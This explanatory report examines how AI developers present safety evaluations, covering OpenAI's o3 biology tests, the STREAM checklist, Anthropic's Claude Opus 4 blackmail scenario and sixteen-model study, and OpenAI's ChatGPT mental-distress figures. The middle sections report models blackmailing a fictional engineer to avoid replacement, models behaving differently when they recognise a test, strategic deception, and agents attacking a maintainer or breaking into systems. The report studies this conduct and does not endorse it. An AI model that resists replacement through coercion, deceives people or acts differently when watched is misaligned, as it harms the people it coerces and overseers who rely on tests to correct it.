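The best-known example is a sentence in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published on April 16. According to OpenAI, several of its biology tests suggested that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help to create known biological threats. Being able to give such help would have put the models in the "High" category and required a report on safeguards. OpenAI gave four sets of results with this statement.

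| Test | Result for o3 and o4-mini | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers on the five stages of making a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage, for versions trained not to refuse | OpenAI considered the test close to its useful limit |
| 350 multiple-choice questions on problems in virology experiments | Above the human average of 40% | Earlier models, including GPT-4o, also beat the human average |
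| 108 open-ended questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Below the experts' consensus score of 54% | All but one version also scored below the median expert, at 42% |
| Multiple-choice questions on unpublished, hands-on knowledge | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% | All versions beat 63%, the level of an expert at the 80th percentile |

OpenAI's models did worse than experts on the protocol questions, and on the last test they beat most individual experts but not the consensus score. Stein-Perlman's claim that the models matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on the last three tests is therefore too strong. The protocol result is the best evidence in the card that o3 was not yet dangerous in a novice's hands. OpenAI could have based its case on this result, but it never explained how much weight the result carried or what score would have indicated danger.

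The virology result shows little about how close a model is to a threshold, since GPT-4o had passed the same mark. The test's format also hid some progress. OpenAI asked the models to choose one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the questions, recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published this recommendation after OpenAI's card, so OpenAI was not ignoring it, but a reader of the card would have seen no improvement in virology.

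Worried readers can take "on the cusp" as a warning that the danger is close, while regulators can take it as reassurance that the model is still below the risk threshold. OpenAI had already used the phrase in the card for Deep Research, an earlier product, so readers could not tell whether o3 was any closer to the threshold.

The phrase held up well as a forecast. OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future", and in June it repeated publicly that higher-risk models were coming, as Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). In July, in the system card *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI put a new product in the "High" category although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Anthropic had made a similar choice for Opus 4 in May. In April OpenAI had treated uncertain evidence as a reason to classify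 its models below the threshold, but by July it treated such evidence as a reason to add safeguards. Either choice can be defended, but the test scores alone don't explain the change.

OpenAI's case on cyberattacks was somewhat better. It wrote that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges, but did not specify how many they would have had to solve. When allowed 12 attempts at each challenge, o3 solved 59% of them. OpenAI also tested both models on two simulated network attacks. Neither model completed either attack, even with hints, unless the testers supplied part of the solution. Readers can see why this clear failure on a relevant test supports OpenAI's conclusion.

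### STREAM: a checklist for model reports

A reader who isn't a specialist may not notice that a report has no human comparison or no threshold. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard list of what a report on chemical and biological tests should contain. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six categories:

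- threat relevance: what danger the test bears on, and what score would suggest that the model has or lacks the ability;
- test construction and grading: how many questions there were, who or what marked them, and how reliably;
- elicitation: which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, tools and prompts;
- model performance: the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs;
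- baseline performance: how human experts did, or why there is no human comparison;
- interpretation: what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether anyone disagreed.

A grader gives each criterion 1 point if the report satisfies it, half a point if the report meets only a specified minimum, and no points otherwise. The grader scores each test in the report separately, except on the interpretation criteria, which apply once to the whole report. A company can withhold sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body and that body confirms in the report that it has checked them. Only information in the report itself counts, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that readers would have to look up in another paper.

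McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. A report could get a perfect score even if the model was unsafe or the tests were poor, because the criteria measure only whether an outsider has enough information to judge.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to the three companies' reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025). They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them.

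| Report | Published | Delay after public release | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | April 16, 2025 | None | 11 of 20 for the protocol test, 8 of 22 for the written answers |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | May 22, 2025 | None | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 27, 2025 | About three months | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

These figures count criteria, not points, so a report that at least partly met 11 criteria could have earned as few as five and a half points. The companies also wrote their reports before the standard existed. Still, Google's report came out last and had the least of this information, so Google did not use the extra time to explain its biological tests better.

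When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Google's results, they showed how much one missing detail can matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Google's own chart compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so it appeared to be a modest improvement. The added comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

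The companies could fix many of the gaps by copying each other. For example, only Google gave uncertainty ranges for its virology score, and only OpenAI and Anthropic compared theirs with human performance. Across all the tests in the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria in this comparison were partly met by at least one company. No company met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and specifying what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Developers can publish sample questions with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in its 2024 study of GPT-4, so security can't fully explain why they are missing. Specifying in advance what would count as a bad result is harder when a company weighs many kinds of evidence together, but Reed and colleagues thought companies could at least publish an illustrative set of results that would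 raise their estimate of the risk.

### What silence tells a reader

The standard argument that sellers gain nothing by staying silent goes back to papers that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose five developers have models whose danger ranges from 1 to 5. Each developer knows its own number and can prove it for free, and readers know this. If nobody publishes, readers assume that every model is average, a 3. The developers with a 1 and a 2 would look better if they published, so they do. Readers then assume that each silent developer has a 4, the average of the remaining numbers, so the developer with a 3 publishes. Readers now assume a 4.5 for the last two, so the developer with a 4 publishes too. Only the developer with a 5 is still silent, and readers can infer its number. Economists call this process unravelling.

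The process can stop early if publishing has drawbacks. A report takes staff time and may delay a launch or reveal methods to competitors. If these drawbacks together are equivalent to 0.6 points on the danger scale, the developer with a 4 will stay silent, because publishing would improve its reputation by only 0.5 points. Security concerns are another drawback. They also give any company a respectable reason to leave something out, so readers can't safely assume the worst.

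Readers also have to notice that something is missing. Suppose half of them don't, and assume that a silent developer has an average model, with a score of 3. If only the developers with a 4 and a 5 are silent, attentive readers assume 4.5 and inattentive readers assume 3, for an average of 3.75. The developer with a 4 therefore looks safer by staying silent than by reporting its score, even if publishing is free.

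The argument also depends on the company having a result to publish. Bankston could not tell in April whether Google was withholding its test results or didn't have them yet. A late report is therefore only weak evidence of danger. If companies with worrying results published late 60% of the time, and companies with good results did so 40% of the time because their staff were busy, a late report would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of worrying results from 20% to about 27%. Google's eventual results were mixed, with no critical level reached and one early warning.

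Readers can infer more from a company's silence when there are fewer innocent explanations for it. The fixed timetable that British lawmakers requested would remove one, because a company that missed its own deadline could no longer say that the report was never due. A checklist such as STREAM helps readers notice what is missing, and confirmation by an independent body lets a company keep dangerous details secret without leaving readers to guess. A clear rule about which models get a report would also help, provided the company sets it before knowing the results. OpenAI's reason for publishing no report on GPT-4.1 would have been more convincing if customers had known the rule beforehand.

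### Reporting after spring 2025

Google changed its practice with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), it wrote that it was including more essential information than in previous cards. It put its assessment of severe risks in a separate document. *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how Google thinks the model could add to harm, for example by making serious cyberattacks cheaper. This partly answers the complaint that test scores had no stated connection to real dangers. But a reader who opens only the card can miss the second document, which is why McCaslin and colleagues wanted everything in one place.

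Comparisons of whole companies depend heavily on what researchers count. In spring 2025, Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety researchers criticized it for the same lack of detail. By December, *AI Transparency Atlas* gave xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic transparency scores of about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Nearly half of the score depends on safety evaluations and critical risks. But it measures how fully a company documents these subjects, so a company can score well without justifying the conclusions it draws from its tests.

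The reassuring conclusion of Reflection's November 2026 report on Beam still did not follow from its numbers. Readers could not complain about lateness or missing results, because Reflection published the numbers while it was still preparing to release the model.

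## Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test: a constructed scenario becomes a headline

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, its 120-page system card included the company's first "alignment assessment", a set of tests for behaviour such as deceiving users or sabotaging their work. In one test, which takes up less than a page, the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Critics that spring had mostly accused companies of reassuring the public without enough evidence, but now they argued over whether an alarming result published by a company justified the alarm.

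### A scenario with two ways out

Anthropic gave Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company, with access to the company's email. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before it starts work) to tell Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

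In the card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs of the scenario, even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the old one's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied the new system had different values.

Anthropic also reported that when Opus 4 could argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, it strongly preferred to do so. To elicit blackmail, the testers therefore designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Anthropic gave no blackmail rate for versions in which the model could also plead. Readers needed that rate most, because a real office assistant can nearly always send an ordinary email.

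In the summary at the start of the assessment, however, Anthropic called extreme acts of self-preservation "rare and difficult to elicit" and wrote that they did not seem to reflect a tendency in ordinary contexts. Both statements can be true because the 84% is a share of the runs of one scenario, while "rare" refers to everything Anthropic tried. If a model blackmailed someone 84% of the time in one scenario and never in 999 others, its average rate across all 1,000 would be below 0.1%. Anthropic gave no count with the word "rare", so readers could not do this calculation for Opus 4.

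### Sixteen models in June

A month later Anthropic published a longer study of 16 models from several developers, with 100 runs per model. Each model played "Alex", an email agent at a fictional company where a new executive called Kyle planned to shut it down that afternoon. In the main version, the model was also told to serve American interests, while the company was adopting a more global outlook. In another version the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement had the same priorities.

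Anthropic disclosed how it had narrowed the model's options. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with the plan. The researchers had also repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

| Model | Replacement threat and conflicting goal | Replacement threat only |
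|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0 |
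| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 |

The first chart in Anthropic's post showed five of the 16 models, all with blackmail rates of 79% or more. Their average was 86%, compared with 62% for all 16. This is selective emphasis, although the full chart appeared further down. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the software developer Simon Willison picked out the study's main caveats but reproduced the five-model blackmail chart. Anthropic also wrote that "most models still blackmailed" when the only pressure was the threat of replacement. Twelve of the 16 did so at least once, but seven had rates of 6% or less, and GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero.

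No model blackmailed anyone in the study's control condition, which had no threat to the model and no conflict over goals. This is good evidence that the threat and the conflict produced the behaviour. When the researchers told Opus 4 directly not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or in real use. It said the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs, and it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those. When it said it was in a test, it blackmailed him 6.5% of the time. Anthropic suggested that realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail than its artificial ones, but acknowledged that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Even the 55.1% rate was far below the rate when the researchers didn't ask the question.

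Near the end of the post, Anthropic wrote that "we forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". It added that the prompts placed the important facts unusually close together, which could have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The name comes from the playwright's rule that a gun on stage should eventually go off, and a model that reads about an affair may similarly assume it is supposed to use that information. Anthropic knew of no such harmful behaviour in real use, by its own models or anyone else's.

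### How the sentence lost its conditions

The finding originally came with several conditions. Four successive versions, from the detailed passage in the card to a social media post a year later, included fewer and fewer of them.

| Version | Wording | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed passage in the card, May 2025 | Opus 4 "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer" | Nothing: the fictional company, the instruction, the two options and the 84% are all there |
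| Summary in the same card | The model "sometimes takes extremely harmful actions" when it has no ethical means | The fictional company and the 84% |
| *Fortune* headline, May 23, 2025 | The model "threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down" | The test, the instruction and the lack of other options |
| Anthropic's post on X, May 2026 | "why Claude chose to blackmail" | The threat of replacement and the name of the model |

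*Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) could reasonably lead someone who saw only the headline to conclude that a real engineer had received a threat. The article itself called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and explained that the model had only two real options (Fortune, 2025). Lack of space doesn't fully explain why the headline left out the most important qualification, that the scenario was simulated, since Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) included it in a seven-word headline.

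PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* quoted the rate of "84% of rollouts" in its headline without mentioning the scenario. The headline also reported a finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that Claude engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Apollo had tested an early version of the model, and Anthropic attributed most of the finding to a flaw that it later largely fixed.

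Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* introduced an error by reporting that the model had started with "less drastic efforts" before turning to blackmail, which makes the behaviour sound like a gradual escalation. Opus 4 preferred milder steps when it had them, but Anthropic had removed those options from the scenario that produced the blackmail.

Anthropic wrote the last version itself. Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quoted the company's post on X about investigating "why Claude chose to blackmail". Anthropic was writing for people who had probably heard of the test, but a newcomer would have thought the sentence described a real incident.

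### Ability, tendency and frequency

The 84% figure could support the claim that Opus 4 can blackmail someone, that it tends to, or that it will in ordinary use. The Axios headline claimed that it can, while PC Gamer's "will resort to blackmail" sounds like a claim about how often it does so in ordinary use.

A single run is enough to show that Opus 4 could find a secret in an inbox, connect it to the person planning the shutdown and write a threat. By 2025 these tasks were not unusually hard for a leading model, so the ability was the least surprising part of the result.

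A tendency is what a model does without being told to do that particular thing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) calls this "propensity" and points out that a model can have the ability to do harm without the propensity, or the reverse. Anthropic has good evidence for a narrow tendency. Opus 4 usually made a threat when it faced replacement, had damaging information and had no other way to stop the shutdown. But the evidence does not establish a general preference for blackmail, because Opus 4 chose other methods when it could. Anthropic itself wrote that nothing in the research suggested that models have "a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously".

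Frequency depends on the world as well as on the model:

frequency of blackmail in use = how often such situations arise × how often the model blackmails someone in them

Anthropic measured only the second factor. Suppose that in one email session in a million, a model faces replacement, finds a secret it could use for blackmail and has no honest way to avoid being replaced. A model that attempted blackmail in 84% of those cases would do so in fewer than one session per million overall, but about 840 times in a billion sessions. The result is therefore no reason to expect blackmail from an office assistant on any particular day, but it matters to a company planning to run vast numbers of agents. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June, when it said that it considered its exact scenarios unlikely in real life but expected similar ones to become more common as businesses used more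 agents.

### *Lessons from a Chimp*

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers wrote down the most impressive moments but did not work out how often such combinations would arise by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it. After he published this, the field lost its funding.

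Summerfield and colleagues found similar habits in work on scheming, starting with a reliance on anecdotes. In a well-known example from the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described the model deceiving a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who retell the story seldom add that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

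They also complained that control conditions were missing or inadequate. If testers tell a model to recommend one dessert and then mention that another is better, it may waver between the two, and nobody would worry. Some studies of resistance to shutdown also give the model two conflicting instructions, but with a more menacing story. Without a harmless version for comparison, readers can't tell how much of the result has to do with shutdown.

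These criticisms apply only partly to the blackmail test. Anthropic reported rates out of 100 runs and published its code, so the June study was not anecdotal. It also had a control condition that removed both the threat and the conflict. But Summerfield and colleagues were right that nobody knew whether the same behaviour would appear in a less contrived scenario. A version that kept the threat but left the ordinary options open would have shown whether it did.

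They also objected to wording that attributes human intentions to models, particularly Anthropic's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". They argued that a model can play many characters, and that an actor who plays a gangster has not shown any willingness to hurt people. This is a good reason to be cautious about inferring a model's inner goals, but it is less relevant to safety, because a model with a real email account would send a real threat whatever character it was playing.

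Wording may also matter less to the public than critics assume. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that describing AI in human terms made little difference to readers' views of it, while articles about the dangers of AI did change their views. The story of the engineer's affair probably alarmed people more than words such as "willing" did, though "blackmail" is hard to replace with a neutral word.

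Defenders of staged tests reply that developers should look for rare failures before a model is widely used. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's safety work, told Axios that such behaviour justified thorough testing. Car makers crash cars on purpose for the same reason, and people don't take the results as an estimate of how often cars crash.

Summerfield and colleagues accepted that anecdotes can point to worst cases, but they wanted evidence that a failure recurs. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and an observer can tell which only by watching repeated calls. They also rejected the idea that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. Much of this disagreement disappears once the decision to act is separated from the description of the evidence. A developer can respond to weak evidence of a serious danger with more tests and safeguards,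 and still tell the public that the evidence is weak.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) dealt with several of these complaints in a July follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They described new simulated cases of sabotage and fraud, and stated in the opening summary that "these are not real-world incidents". They gave error bars for their rates and explained that 20 runs per model were too few to rank the models. They also warned that a low rate for a model might only mean that they had not found the version of the scenario most likely to make it fail.

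### Publicity and the price of disclosure

Some people on social media called the blackmail test a marketing ploy. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later gave this view some support, telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people", as quoted by Willison (2026).

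One unnamed employee does not speak for the whole company, but the remark fits how the researchers built the scenario, adjusting it until the models misbehaved at high rates. An experiment designed to persuade can still produce a true result, but readers need to know how the researchers designed it, and Anthropic told them. Anthropic also did not present the 84% figure as a measure of how dangerous Opus 4 was in general, and it is a poor one.

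The finding would have been a strange advertisement for the model. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reported a backlash on social media, where some people thought the results would make users distrust both Opus 4 and Anthropic. The blackmail passage was also on page 28 of the card, after a summary that played down such behaviour. The June study served Anthropic's commercial interests better, because it showed that competitors' models did the same thing. The policy motive is better documented than the commercial one, and it can exist alongside honest concern.

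Goldman worried that the backlash would lead other companies to disclose less. Her examples, OpenAI's missing report on GPT-4.1 and Google's late one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, don't support this, because both cases arose weeks before the blackmail result became public. The backlash also didn't stop Anthropic from publishing a much larger study within a month.

The June results support her argument better. In May, a reader who judged companies by their headlines would have thought Anthropic's model unusually dangerous. In the June test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a blackmail rate of 95% and Opus 4 had 96%, even though the researchers had tuned the scenario on Claude models. Google had avoided bad publicity in May because nobody had published such a test of its model. If readers punish only the company that looks for a problem, other companies have a reason not to look.

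This is a reason not to treat a disclosure as proof that one company is worse than its competitors, but the disclosure is still open to criticism. Asking Anthropic to report the blackmail rate when the model has an honest option, or to include all 16 models in the first chart, would make the next report more useful without giving companies more reason to withhold findings. Goldman similarly wanted more openness, with enough context for the public to understand what companies disclose.

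### A perfect score on a famous test

In May 2026 Anthropic explained what it thought had gone wrong in a short post and a longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, and the developer then trains it further to behave well. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of this safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that acting as an email agent facing shutdown was too unfamiliar for that training to cover, so the model fell back on patterns from its original text and treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story".

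They had some direct evidence for this. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to that character. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This explanation supports both sides of the earlier argument. Summerfield and colleagues had suspected that the models were playing a part in a story the researchers had written, and Anthropic came to a similar view. But the staged test is also strong evidence that such tests are worth running, because it exposed a real gap in Anthropic's safety training, which the company then worked to close.

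On X, Anthropic gave a simpler explanation, attributing the behaviour to internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical account is more cautious, with science fiction as the most likely source of the pattern and incomplete safety training as the reason it persisted. Better stories did improve behaviour, but that improvement does not show what caused the problem. Palat left out almost all the limits of the evidence and reported that the behaviour had been "fully removed from newer models".

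Anthropic had reported a test result. According to its *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored perfectly on this evaluation, never resorting to blackmail.

Haiku 4.5 could probably have received this score even if it were still unsafe. Kutasov and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but no other released model, on scenarios resembling the test. They warned that such training can remove the measured behaviour while leaving the broader problem in place. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike those in its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

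Willison quotes a passage of the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* in which Anthropic said it was withholding the full results. The model had often stated that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. Seven months later, Anthropic counted the same model as the first in its series of perfect scores.

Other evidence suggests that recognizing the test explains only part of the improvement. Lynch and colleagues reported that when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to being tested, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%, still far below Opus 4's 96%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model had also improved on tests it could not have told apart from ordinary use.

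The perfect scores from Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence, since Anthropic did not train those models on similar scenarios. But the test was famous by then, and the newer models' training data may have included descriptions of it. Also, a model that blackmails nobody in 100 runs could still have a true blackmail rate of up to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the result for Opus 4.5 was "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations", and that Anthropic's methods could not yet rule out catastrophic actions by a model acting on its own.

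Real incidents in 2026 took other forms. Lynch and colleagues recount that an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

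## OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT users in mental distress: percentages and head counts

Anthropic's blackmail test measured a rate in a staged situation, and nobody knew how often anything similar happened in real use. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates, based on real use, of how many people showed signs of a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT in a given week. The percentages OpenAI gave looked small, but many news outlets converted them into head counts, which looked large.

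### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how common three kinds of distress were among ChatGPT users. It also announced an update to ChatGPT's default model, made with help from more than 170 clinicians. Reporters had spent much of that year describing people who became delusional or suicidal during long exchanges with ChatGPT, and the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued OpenAI.

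| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Fall in bad responses in real use since August | Fall in bad responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Score on hard test cases, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
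| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The three groups overlap, so readers can't add them up. A "bad response" here is any that did not fully comply with OpenAI's written guides to good behaviour, so the term covers both minor and dangerous lapses.

OpenAI put the 65 to 80% reduction in the subtitle, as Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University pointed out in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The clinicians' lower figures came further down. The two sets of figures measure different changes, because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while OpenAI measured the 65 to 80% reduction in real use against the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable.

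A bigger problem with the 65% reduction is that OpenAI never gave the starting rate. If the August model responded badly in 10% of conversations about suicide, a 65% reduction would lower the rate to 3.5%, or 42,000 bad responses a week, assuming 1.2 million such conversations. If it responded badly in 1% of them, the new rate would be 0.35%, or 4,200 bad responses a week. Readers can use ChatGPT's user count to convert the 0.15% into a number of people, but no public figure lets them convert the 65% into a number of bad responses.

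The jump from 27% to 92% should also be discounted somewhat. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. A test built from one model's failures will overstate the next model's improvement. If two equally good models each failed at random in a tenth of conversations, the second would still get 90% right on the conversations where the first failed. Real failures are less random, so this probably explains only part of the rise. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had when the August model came out, failure rates fell by a little under half, from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11%, which is still a clear improvement.

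Outside evidence also suggests that ChatGPT has improved but still often fails. A lab at MIT found the newer model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to a *New York Times* investigation reproduced by MIT Media Lab as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. But Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (March 2026) reported that ChatGPT often responds inappropriately to prompts that suggest psychosis.

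### Percentages in the post, people in the headlines

OpenAI's post called these conversations "extremely rare" and did not mention how many people use ChatGPT. Earlier that month, chief executive Sam Altman had said it had 800 million weekly users, so reporters could calculate the head counts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs of mental* suggested that the company had used percentages "ostensibly to highlight" how small the share was.

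OpenAI also gave each figure as a share of messages, which made it smaller again. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the share of users who showed them, because most people in a crisis also send ordinary messages. Gizmodo calculated that this is still 1.8 million of the about 18 billion messages sent each week.

Headlines mostly depended on which part of OpenAI's post a writer started from. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) used the head count, as did a Sky News story that V2 Radio published as *Over 1.2m people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide*. eMarketer titled its summary for business readers *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. In Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, the journalist Casey Newton gave both percentages and head counts,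 and wrote that numbers that looked low as percentages were "disturbingly large in absolute terms".

The percentage and the head count are equivalent frames, but they suit different decisions. A parent wondering about one child needs the rate, which for suicidal planning is about one user in 670. A health service deciding how many crisis counsellors to hire needs the number of people. Neither is more honest, though readers would not have had to look up the user count if the post had included it.

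Some of the coverage misreported OpenAI's figures. The BMJ, a medical journal, wrote in the headline of *ChatGPT* (2025) that more than a million users a week showed signs of "mental health distress and mania", but OpenAI estimated about half that number for mania and psychosis together. ABC7 reported that OpenAI "admits" ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. That figure is the failure rate on the hard test cases, which OpenAI had warned was not representative of ordinary use. Sky News made the same mistake when it inferred from the test that "tens of thousands of people" might be seeing harmful content. OpenAI made the mistake easier to make by not publishing the failure rate in ordinary use.

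Later publications applied OpenAI's rates to other user counts. By August 2026 ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, and Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied this by the old 0.15% to get 1.35 million people. That was 150,000 more than the earlier count, with no new measurement of the rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applied the 0.15% to American users of all the main chatbots, assuming they behave like ChatGPT users. The paper acknowledged that any error in this assumption matters more as ChatGPT's market share falls.

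### Why rare cases are hard to count

OpenAI uses an automated system to flag worrying conversations. Two measures of how well such a system works are recall, the share of worrying conversations it flags, and precision, the share of flagged conversations that are actually worrying.

Suppose that 560,000 of 800 million users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. (The 80% and the 0.1% are illustrative assumptions, not OpenAI's figures.) The detector finds 448,000 true cases and misses 112,000. It also raises about 799,000 false alarms, so only 36% of the 1.25 million people it flags are true cases. The share is this low because users without these signs outnumber those with them by more than 1,400 to one.

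This detector would flag 0.16% of users, more than twice the true rate, and it would flag 0.1% even if nobody was ill. OpenAI's 0.07% therefore can't be the raw output of a detector this prone to false alarms. Either OpenAI's system makes fewer false alarms or the company corrected its count, perhaps by having people check a sample, but it did not explain which.

If 0.07% is the raw share of users the detector flagged, the true number depends heavily on its false-alarm rate, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. Still assuming that the detector catches 80% of true cases, about 600,000 people have the symptoms if it wrongly flags 0.01% of other users, but only about 200,000 do if it wrongly flags 0.05%. This uncertainty matters much more than whether the figure is given as "0.07%" or "560,000", although the head count looks more exact.

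OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty in general terms, writing that small differences in measurement could have a significant effect on the numbers. A footnote explained that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives", and compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. This is a good explanation, and few companies include one. But OpenAI published neither its precision nor its recall, so readers could not tell how uncertain the estimate was, or whether it was more likely to be too high or too low.

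### What a weekly rate leaves out

The rates are for a single week, so a reader can't tell how many people they add up to over a year. At 1.2 million people talking about suicide each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to 62 million, if they are different people each week.

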